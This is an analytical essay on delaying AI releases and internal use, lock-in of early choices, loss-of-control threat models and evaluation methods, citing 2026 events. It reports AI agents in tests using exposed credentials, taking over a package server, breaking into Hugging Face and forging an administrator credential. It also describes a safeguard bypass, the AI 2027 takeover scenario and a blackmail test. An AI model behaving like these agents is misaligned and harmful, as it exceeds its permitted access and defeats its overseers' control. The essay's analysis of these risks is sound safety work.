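Fewer people can misuse a model while its public release is delayed. A developer can vet a few thousand employees and partners, but not hundreds of millions of customers. Waiting also gives defenders time to prepare. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, US officials asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release the model in stages so that intelligence agencies could identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use it.

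A developer can also use the time to improve its own safeguards. OpenAI tests its models with prompts designed to trick them into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale on 9 July, refused 59% of these. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, released eight weeks later, refused 91.5%. Safeguards can evidently improve a lot in two months, though the wait can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI also trained Astra with new techniques.

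In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing development itself. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to show how a dangerous AI might behave. Amodei compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But delaying only the release doesn't provide that time if the company spends the delay using the model to build a stronger one.

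### The case against

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, advises companies not to delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The project is a group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how people might lose control of AI.

The post describes an AI takeover as the end of a repeating process. A company uses its newest AI internally to help build a more capable one, which it then releases. If the new AI is both motivated and able to seize power, it does so. Otherwise, the company uses it to help build the next one. Although the takeover happens after a public release, a safety check just before release would come after the previous AI had already shaped the new one's goals.

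In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 fully automates its company's research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which is misaligned. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, and a safety check that year would be far too late.

Delaying public release also widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model open to the public. Voters, officials and outside researchers then judge AI by systems well behind the frontier, while a few people have abilities that nobody else can match. The public also lacks tools that could help with safety research or with reaching agreements. The post guesses that a limited release to partners loses most of the benefits of a public one. One of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry, calling internal-only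 use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

There is some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. At twice the old pace, delaying release by 15 weeks leaves the public as far behind as a 30-week delay would have before.

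The events of summer 2026 also support part of the argument, because limiting who outside OpenAI could use GPT-5.6 did nothing to prevent an attack that began inside the company. On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies that the government had approved. The same day, agents in OpenAI's own tests took over the company's package server. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face two days later.

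Releasing GPT-5.6 earlier wouldn't have prevented the attack either, so the attack is a better argument for controlling internal use than for releasing models sooner. An earlier release might not even have revealed the danger, since OpenAI's agents seem to behave much better in its public products than in the laboratory.

### Misuse, competitors and sudden jumps

*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, at least for the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. It doesn't count Mythos among those models. Over one to five years, it considers the effect unclear, because wide use teaches people what the models can do and lets more defenders work with them. In the longer term, it expects delay to do harm, because the worst threats may be technologies that future superintelligences invent, and specific defences prepared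 now would help little against them.

The long-term claim is the most speculative, and a supporter of delay can reply that people have to get through the short term first. The balance also depends on the kind of misuse. The post accepts that attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in hacking. But a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering many defenders, whereas a security team needs the same skills as the hackers. A company could therefore release a model with strict limits on biology and still have good reason to delay releasing its hacking abilities.

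Delaying a release protects the public only until a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a complete halt to development, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Anthropic used a similar argument in February 2026 when it dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. The company warned in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

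Yet a release can speed up competitors, who can use the new model in their own research or train their own models on its outputs. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of early release. It suggests blocking customers from using the model for frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun trying to do. That could help, but requests for help with AI research are often hard to distinguish from other programming requests.

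Many people in the AI industry would prefer a coordinated slowdown. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which notes that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing automated AI development worldwide.

Opponents of delay also fear that a sudden jump in capability will catch the public unprepared. A steady delay doesn't by itself cause this. If a company finishes a slightly better model every 10 weeks and always waits 20 weeks to release it, the public still gets a small improvement every 10 weeks. A jump happens when the delay ends abruptly, for instance because a thief posts the weights online, or when the company skips several models and then releases a much stronger one. The wider the gap between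 the company's unreleased models and its public ones at that moment, the bigger the jump. A company can reduce this risk by releasing weaker or more restricted versions along the way, but it can't control when a theft happens.

### How long to wait

A simple formula makes the disagreement more exact. Let *h* be the risk that internal use adds each week, and *m* the risk of misuse if the company releases the model at once. Suppose that defences improve steadily, so that the misuse risk shrinks at a rate *k*. The total risk of a delay of *T* weeks is then

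*hT* + *m*·*e*^(−*kT*)

Each further week of waiting adds *h* and removes about *km*·*e*^(−*kT*) of misuse risk. Early on, the reduction may be much larger than the cost, but it shrinks as the defences improve. The best time to release is when the two are equal:

*h* = *km*·*e*^(−*kT*), so *T* = (1/*k*)·ln(*km*/*h*)

This holds when *km* is greater than *h*. Otherwise even the first week of delay adds more risk than it removes, and the company should release at once.

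Suppose that immediate release carries a 5% risk of serious misuse and that *k* is 0.1, so the misuse risk halves about every seven weeks. These numbers and the weekly risks in the table are invented.

| Weekly risk of internal use | Best delay | Total risk with the best delay | Total risk with immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | About 23 weeks | 1.7% | 5% |
| 0.2% | About 9 weeks | 3.8% | 5% |
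| 0.5% or more | None | 5% | 5% |

Underestimating the weekly risk can cancel the benefit of delaying release. If a company waits 23 weeks because it thinks the weekly risk is 0.05%, but the true figure is 0.2%, its total risk is 5.1%, slightly higher than if it had released the model at once.

How fast defences improve is also very uncertain. Between Sol and Astra, the share of forbidden hacking requests that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5% in eight weeks. If misuse risk fell in proportion, *k* would be about 0.2. But open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them in the 30 weeks after it announced Project Glasswing. On that measure, *k* would be about 0.004, and the formula would favour immediate release for every weekly risk in the table.

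Both figures are crude, because Astra is a more dangerous model than Sol and maintainers had only just received many of the reports, but they suggest that a delay does more good when the developer can fix the problem itself than when thousands of volunteers have to. A faster rate can nevertheless shorten the best delay, because the defences are ready sooner. With a weekly risk of 0.05%, the best delay is 23 weeks when *k* is 0.1 and 15 weeks when *k* is 0.2.

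### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is that internal use continues after release. If staff use the model in the same way before and after, releasing it doesn't remove the weekly risk of an accident. For the choice of release date, *h* should therefore include only the risk that release would end, such as the risk that a fault goes unnoticed because no outsider can examine the model. A supporter of delay can accept that internal use is very dangerous and still think this portion of the risk is small. The AI Futures Project's argument requires it to be large, so public access would have to make internal use safer, for example through discoveries by outside researchers or political pressure on the company.

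The formula holds the weekly risk constant, as did the earlier calculation of state risk. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable.

The calculation also adds together harms of very different severity. If a disaster from internal use would be ten times as bad as one from misuse, its weekly risk of 0.05% should count as 0.5%, and the best delay falls from 23 weeks to none. People could therefore agree on every probability and still choose different release dates, depending on whether they most fear an AI takeover or a wave of ransomware.

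The formula also leaves out competitors. If a rival will release a comparable model in week 8, waiting until week 23 brings little extra protection. The formula doesn't count the benefits customers lose while they wait, either.

Finally, *h* is fixed in the formula, but a company can lower it. Suppose the company stops using the model and only stores its weights, and the weekly risk falls to 0.01%. The best delay then grows to 39 weeks, and the total risk falls to about 0.5%. Delaying internal use along with release can therefore reduce the danger much more than choosing the best release date.

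### Delays to public release in 2026

Ordinary customers waited 15 weeks longer than Anthropic's staff for a model like Mythos Preview. On 9 June they got Claude Fable 5, which Harvey (2026) describes in *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* as the first "Mythos-class" model available to them. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards than the version for selected partners.

Customers had Fable 5 for three days before the Commerce Department's order of 12 June forced Anthropic to withdraw it and Mythos 5. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed the concern was a way of bypassing the model's safeguards, essentially by asking it to read some code and fix the code's flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's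 GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.

If Anthropic was right, the order took a useful tool away from defenders and did little to prevent misuse, because criminals could use another model. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the government's evidence. Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

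The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security problems, according to DW. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026).

The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, and the public waited another 13 days while a government testing centre examined the model.

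It's unclear how voluntary this was. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official insisted that companies need no permission to release a model and pointed to a 2 June executive order that rules out mandatory licensing. But the government had just forced a rival's models off the market, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree. The arrangement also shows how delay can concentrate power. For almost two weeks, officials decided case by case which companies could use one of the best models in the world, without making their criteria clear.

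### Delays to internal use and training

After the break-in at Hugging Face, companies also began to slow their own work. OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then let each kind of work resume once it was secure. It also paused reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

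On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It slowed Astra's development and stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios reported that in a separate test on 19 July, a model from the same family as Astra had already used key material left behind by other agents to make itself a new administrator credential. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, at first reserving its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

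OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model, one of these precautions, takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. Anthropic said in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

By November, Anthropic was announcing delays of its own. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't good enough, and had restricted internal use of one model while it improved monitoring. It had also postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making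 AI more capable.

| Measure | Public release | Internal use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos-class models, February to June | 15-week wait | Continued | Continued |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Stopped for almost three weeks | Stopped for foreign staff | Continued |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June to July | 13-day wait | Continued | Continued |
| OpenAI's pauses, July to September | Astra delayed | Work stopped until it met new security rules | Two-week pause, longer for the largest run |
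| Anthropic's pause on general release, announced November | Stopped until filters improve | Restricted for one model | Continued |
| Anthropic's training delay, announced November | Probably later for the next model | Probably later for the next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced November | No direct effect | No capabilities research with the new model | Slows later models indirectly |

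The measures from before the break-in mostly widened the gap between internal and public models, because the companies kept working with models that the public couldn't use. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's training delay fit the AI Futures Project's advice better because they also slowed development. Anthropic's pause on general release could still widen the gap if staff get full use of the new models before customers do.

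### How much time the pauses gain

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though this may be slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues, and its staff can still improve their methods and get more out of the models they already have.

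Some people also doubt that the delay is a real sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026), asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pre-training and be using its chips for post-training instead. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic would be unlikely to reassign that many people just to disguise a normal training schedule.

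The forecast also covers only part of the delay's purpose. Amodei said the aims were to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment. The company still gets six weeks to work on its security, even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, because it would apply again with each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

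Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates for a 60-to-90-day wait are similar, at about two months for automated AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. But both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

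A waiting period of that length could also answer the main objection to delaying release. In the example with a weekly risk of 0.2%, the best delay is about 64 days. If the law barred a company from using a new model for AI research for 90 days, the company could spend nine weeks improving its safeguards and still release the model before starting work on a successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends releasing models that can nearly automate AI research to the public before using them for that research. If only one company followed the rule, its competitors could use its best model for their research before it could, so the rule would probably have to apply to them too.

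## What becomes hard to change once AI is embedded

A model's transitional period ends when people use it widely and depend on it so much that it is hard to remove or change. Until then, a few people can correct a mistake. The developer can retrain the model, or its first partners can disconnect it. Afterwards, the same correction may require thousands of firms to agree on it, pay for it and do without the system in the meantime. A fault that nobody notices until the model is embedded is likely to last longer and cost more to fix.

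### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. They learn about the effects as the technology spreads, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

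Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Now the harms are obvious but change is difficult, because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. A bank whose payment software consists largely of code written by an AI agent would have a similar problem. To replace the agent, it might also have to replace the software, the tests and the way its staff work.

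Collingridge thought better forecasting was a hopeless answer, so he looked for ways to keep technologies easy to change. He advised people to prefer correctable decisions, where a mistake is quick and cheap to find, does little damage, and takes little time or money to fix. Genus and Stirling point out that he also recommended keeping several technologies available, choosing options with low fixed costs, and building many small units instead of a few huge ones. A hospital that followed this advice might try an agent on one ward first, sign a short contract, and keep enough staff who can book appointments without it.

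Keeping a technology correctable costs money, as Collingridge acknowledged. Croy (1996) argues in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that this cost undermines the advice. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from petrol cars, nobody could judge how much to spend on being able to correct it. A developer can't put its whole budget into finding and fixing errors, so it needs at least a rough prediction of how bad they will be. Croy thinks people often have one, because knowledge is a matter of degree. For example, people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars.

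In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) add that Collingridge is vague about when "early" becomes "late", and that his criteria, applied strictly, might stop new technologies altogether. These objections are good reasons not to require every decision to be correctable, but they matter less when keeping a decision correctable takes little effort. For example, a bank doesn't need a precise forecast to see that it should keep last month's working version of its payment software.

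### How early choices last

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how this can make a technology hard to replace even if it isn't the best one. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, other drivers have a good reason to join it. Soon everyone drives on that side, even if the other side would be better, and paying a few drivers to switch would achieve nothing.

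An urn of coloured balls shows why the early choices matter most. Start with one red and one black ball. Draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. If the urn holds *N* balls and a share *s* of them have the colour drawn, that share rises by

(1 − *s*) ÷ (*N* + 1)

The first draw therefore raises the drawn colour's share from one half to two thirds. The hundredth draw can change the shares by at most about one percentage point, and the thousandth by at most about a tenth of a point. An imbalance also becomes harder to correct. If the urn is two-thirds red, making the colours equal takes one extra black ball after the first draw and 334 after a thousand draws.

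Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, shows that each colour's share of the balls in this urn always settles to a fixed value, but that every value is equally likely. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up the majority. One colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls only a fifth of the time, so the urn models lasting early luck rather than monopoly.

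A monopoly requires a stronger advantage for the leader. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes more general urns, in which the chance of adding a colour depends on its current share but need not equal it. Suppose each step draws three balls, returning each one before the next draw, and adds a ball of whichever colour came up most. When the urn is two-thirds red, the chance of adding red is 74% instead of 67%. Under this rule, one colour eventually takes over almost completely.

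Arthur's own model also ends in monopoly. Puffert gives a numerical version in *Path Dependence*. Half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each buyer initially values the preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each technology gains 1 in value for every ten people who have adopted it. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even buyers who would otherwise prefer B get more value from A. If buyers arrive at random, one technology gains such a lead after an average of 21², or 441, adopters.

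A subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 per person would win back the people who prefer B when A has just taken that lead, but the subsidy would have to be more than 98 per person when A leads by 1,000.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people can often foresee and avoid a bad outcome. For example, the owner of a better technology could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that people often don't know which technology is better until the market has settled. AI adds a further difficulty, because a supplier has a reason to subsidise what its customers will eventually pay for, and those customers may not pay much to protect outsiders from an agent that misbehaves.

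### Which AI choices resemble the urn

According to Puffert, a choice can become hard to reverse when the parts of a system have to fit together, the choice becomes more valuable as others make it, and people make investments that are costly to undo.

A standard for connecting agents to other software could meet all three. Each new program that supports the standard makes it more useful to everyone else. Suppose the first version has no reliable way to record which person approved an action. Its designers could add one in an afternoon while only ten programs use the standard. Once ten thousand programs use it, their owners all have to update them, and an agent may still be able to act without a reliable record of approval through any program that hasn't been updated.

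Default permissions for AI agents are less clearly hard to change. A supplier can change a setting overnight, and one customer can usually restrict its own agents without waiting for others. But if agents can change live software without approval by default, customers will arrange their work around the speed this allows. They may cut reviewers, and a later rule requiring approval would then leave them with a queue of changes and too few people to review them.

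Dependence on one supplier comes mostly from investments that are hard to undo. A bank that has connected its records to one company's agent, trained its staff to use it and written its procedures around it would have to do much of this again to switch, even if no other bank used that agent. It could make switching easier by running a second supplier's agent on part of the work.

A hosted model by itself is much easier to replace. If two models accept the same instructions and use the same tools, a company can swap one for the other in a day, and the swap is no harder if a billion people have used the first one. But the need for some model of that kind can still be deeply embedded. A bank might have five agents to choose from and still be unable to operate without at least one of them.

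The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends keeping human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback and shutdown available wherever damage could be widespread and hard to reverse. A company can test whether it still has these options by switching its AI agent off for a day and seeing what stops working.

### The state of vulnerability

Embedding can also extend an AI system's reach, bringing society closer to what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which a loss of control needs only a trigger. That trigger could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, a fault in a system whose aims are as intended. For example, when users asked an early language model about a rare string of letters, it explained the word "distribute" instead.

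Two paths can lead to this state. On the human-led path, people give a system broad access in a high-stakes setting because they misjudge it, accept the risk for the benefits, or fear falling behind a competitor. On the AI-led path, the system gets around its limits and acquires resources that nobody meant it to have. The paths can also combine, as when OpenAI gave many of its agents the same login to a package server and the agents then found a way to take the server over.

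Stix and colleagues' prediction that society will eventually reach this state assumes that AI will become more capable and that people will give it wider permissions. The first assumption looks well supported. In November 2025, they noted an apparent consensus among experts that existing AI couldn't cause a loss of control. Eight months later, agents found previously unknown flaws in commercial software and used them to break into another company. This was far less serious than the large-scale disasters they have in mind, but it was a clear advance in a relevant skill.

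The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more ways to act than earlier models and stepped in less often. But after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code in its research systems until it had secured those systems. Companies can evidently reduce permissions after an incident, at least while they still control the AI system. Governments may do little to make companies reduce permissions. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for limiting permissions and controlling deployment, though it looked only at public information.

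Even if both premises are true, society becomes vulnerable only if AI systems gain enough access before defences improve. The claim is hard to test because nobody can yet say how much capability that would take, so people who agree on every fact about today's systems could still disagree about whether society is already vulnerable. The claim would be easier to test if it were limited to one scenario, such as an agent shutting down a country's hospitals. Researchers could then list the access the agent would need and count the systems that have it.

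They then argue that a vulnerable society will probably lose control at some point, because it can't rule out every malfunction. They write that "every deployment is a roll of the dice". This is a state risk in Bostrom's sense. If the chance of disaster were 1% every year, the cumulative chance would reach 63% over a century. But if the annual chance started at 1% and fell by a twentieth each year, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 18%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a disaster can be possible in any year without being likely to ever happen.

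Stix and colleagues think people might be able to hold off a disaster with good monitoring, strict safeguards and emergency plans. Whether the yearly risk falls depends partly on people still being able to withdraw permissions that turn out to be dangerous. If a power company can no longer run its grid without an AI agent and is then warned about the agent, it may have to choose between a blackout and continuing to use it.

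### Losing influence without an accident

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need human work to run. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages and with them much of their influence as consumers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to do what its citizens want, and those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

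In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have less and less say in how the economy develops. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, so testing a model for dangerous behaviour before release wouldn't reveal it. It can't happen while a system has only a few users, but choices people make during that time can lead towards it.

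Kulveit and colleagues call one such choice anticipatory disinvestment. People stop developing a skill because they expect AI to replace it, which makes the replacement more likely and more necessary. Suppose a bank with 100 programmers tries a new agent in a limited release, is impressed, and stops hiring trainees. If 8% of the programmers leave each year, the bank has about 43 after ten years. The bank could make this decision before the agent was good enough to replace anyone. If the agent later disappoints, the bank has to compete for experienced programmers, who may be scarce because other firms stopped training them too.

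Collingridge described a similar loop in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners build extra power stations because they forecast high demand, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario contains only feedback that makes the problem worse. In the past, people have organised against technologies and changed what happened. An expectation can also have the opposite effect from the one in the bank example. If workers believe that AI will take their jobs, they may resist it long before it is able to.

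Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that it might fail because companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and voters who might restrain them. Their disagreement with Jedlička is therefore largely about timing. A strike loses most of its force once machines can do the strikers' jobs, so Jedlička's objection is strongest for the years before AI is embedded, when people still have this kind of power. Jedlička expects that AI's spread could bring major social conflict, so even early resistance might not be peaceful.

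### What wide use teaches

Wide use is also how people learn to make a technology safe, although we have so far treated it mainly as a loss of control. Arthur describes "learning by using", in which experience with a technology leads to more efficient and reliable versions. Supersonic aircraft, for instance, improved rapidly once they were flying.

Rare faults also appear sooner when a system has more users. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions. If 200 employees each run ten sessions a day, they will see the fault about once every 50 days. With 100 million sessions a day, it will happen about a thousand times daily. The developer would almost certainly notice it, but a thousand people a day may be harmed until the developer fixes it.

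History also offers some evidence that people can make an embedded technology much less harmful without giving it up. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that regulation often lags behind a technology and then catches up. Coal power was thoroughly embedded in the United States when tighter controls helped cut the estimated deaths from its pollution from 23,600 a year in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Commercial flying has become steadily safer over decades.

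Parson attributes such successes to particular conditions. In many cases the harm came through something familiar and measurable, such as a known pollutant. In aviation and nuclear power, the risks were harder to calculate, but competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or used highly standardised designs. They could build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle.

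AI does not meet these conditions well. Parson includes it among the technologies whose risks are hardest to manage, because the term covers many different things and the dangers depend on how people use them. Hosted models may be an exception, since a few companies run them and can update every copy at once. Those companies could share reports of failures, as airlines do.

Catching up late also works only if the damage doesn't become sudden or irreversible first, as Parson says of environmental harm. Wide use is therefore a good way to find out that an agent often deletes files or gives bad medical advice, but a poor way to find out whether it would shut down a whole country's hospitals once in ten years.

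## What early research foresaw and what it missed

If wide use is a poor way to discover rare disasters, someone has to look for them while a system still has few users. Collingridge thought it was hopeless to rely on better forecasting, but AI developers and outside researchers now put a lot of work into it. The break-ins of 2026 are a rough test of their forecasts, because several groups had already written down what they feared.

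### Ways of looking ahead

The simplest method is a taxonomy, which sorts imaginable dangers into categories. An empty category prompts people to ask what belongs there, and Turchin and Denkenberger say their table led them to several risks that others had overlooked. A taxonomy can't show how likely a danger is or whether the list is complete, and they warned that theirs was probably missing some of the most serious risks. They also deliberately left out some possible targets of AI-driven computer viruses to avoid giving terrorists ideas.

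A threat model describes who would cause a particular harm, what they would need, and what stands in their way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures these needs as rungs on a ladder. A state with its own nuclear industry already has many of the rungs for building a bomb, and AI might add one or two. An ordinary person has hardly any, and an AI that explains uranium enrichment still doesn't supply centrifuges. Work this careful seems to be uncommon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a growing number of taxonomies, but says that frameworks for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

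A staged scenario puts a model in an invented situation designed to elicit misbehaviour, as Anthropic's blackmail test did. Researchers can rerun the scenario with one detail changed, which helps them work out what causes the behaviour. They learn much less about how often such a situation would arise in real use.

Researchers also train models with a deliberate fault, such as a hidden goal, and ask colleagues who don't know the fault to find it. Since the researchers know the right answer, they can measure how often a detection method works. But a team that finds nine out of ten planted faults may do worse with faults that arise by accident, which may not resemble the planted ones.

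Tabletop exercises test people rather than models. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had participants respond under time pressure to a simulated loss of control at a leading AI company. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that monitoring and emergency response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to shut a system down, but not how a real system would behave, because the organisers decide what the AI does.

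Forecasts usually extend a measured trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Progress from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks, which is four doublings, would take 32 months at the slower rate and about 19 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

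The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the hacking skills of today's models follow a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump. That may be true of the direction, since models had been getting better at hacking for years. But a hospital that had planned its defences around those skills doubling every eight months would still have been unprepared for how fast they improved.

Reviewing near misses, where something went wrong without doing much harm, can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. It works only if someone notices the events and recognises what they have in common. OpenAI has described some examples. On 13 May 2026, an agent in training searched Hugging Face for a missing file using a login token left exposed online. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository there. One agent then set up a small program on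 the site to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, but its agents had been using strangers' Hugging Face credentials two months before they did so on a far larger scale. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### One test from question to result

In April 2026, AISI wanted to know whether Mythos Preview could carry out a complete attack on a company's network by itself. The model could already solve 73% of separate expert-level hacking puzzles, and no model could solve any of these before April 2025. But a real attack takes many steps in the right order, across many machines, and an attacker who can't complete one step may get nowhere.

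AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. The model has to find its way in, steal passwords, move between machines and take data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the testers group these steps into nine milestones and record how far each attempt gets, so they can compare models that never finish. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

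AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Three successes in ten attempts show that the model has the ability, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its reliability precisely. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but AISI could not say how the model would do against good defences.

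Mythos Preview failed another simulation, Cooling Tower, in which the target is an industrial control system. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was unable to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, before the industrial part. AISI was right to be cautious, because a newer version of Mythos later succeeded. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that it solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

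How far a failure supports the claim that an ability is absent depends on how often a model with the ability would fail anyway. If *a* is the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and *f* is the chance that an able model fails, then after a failure

*P*(able, given failure) = *af* ÷ (*af* + 1 − *a*)

Suppose the testers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is able to do the task. If an able model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If an able model would fail 40% of the time, perhaps because it could get stuck on something unrelated, a failure lowers the chance only to 29%.

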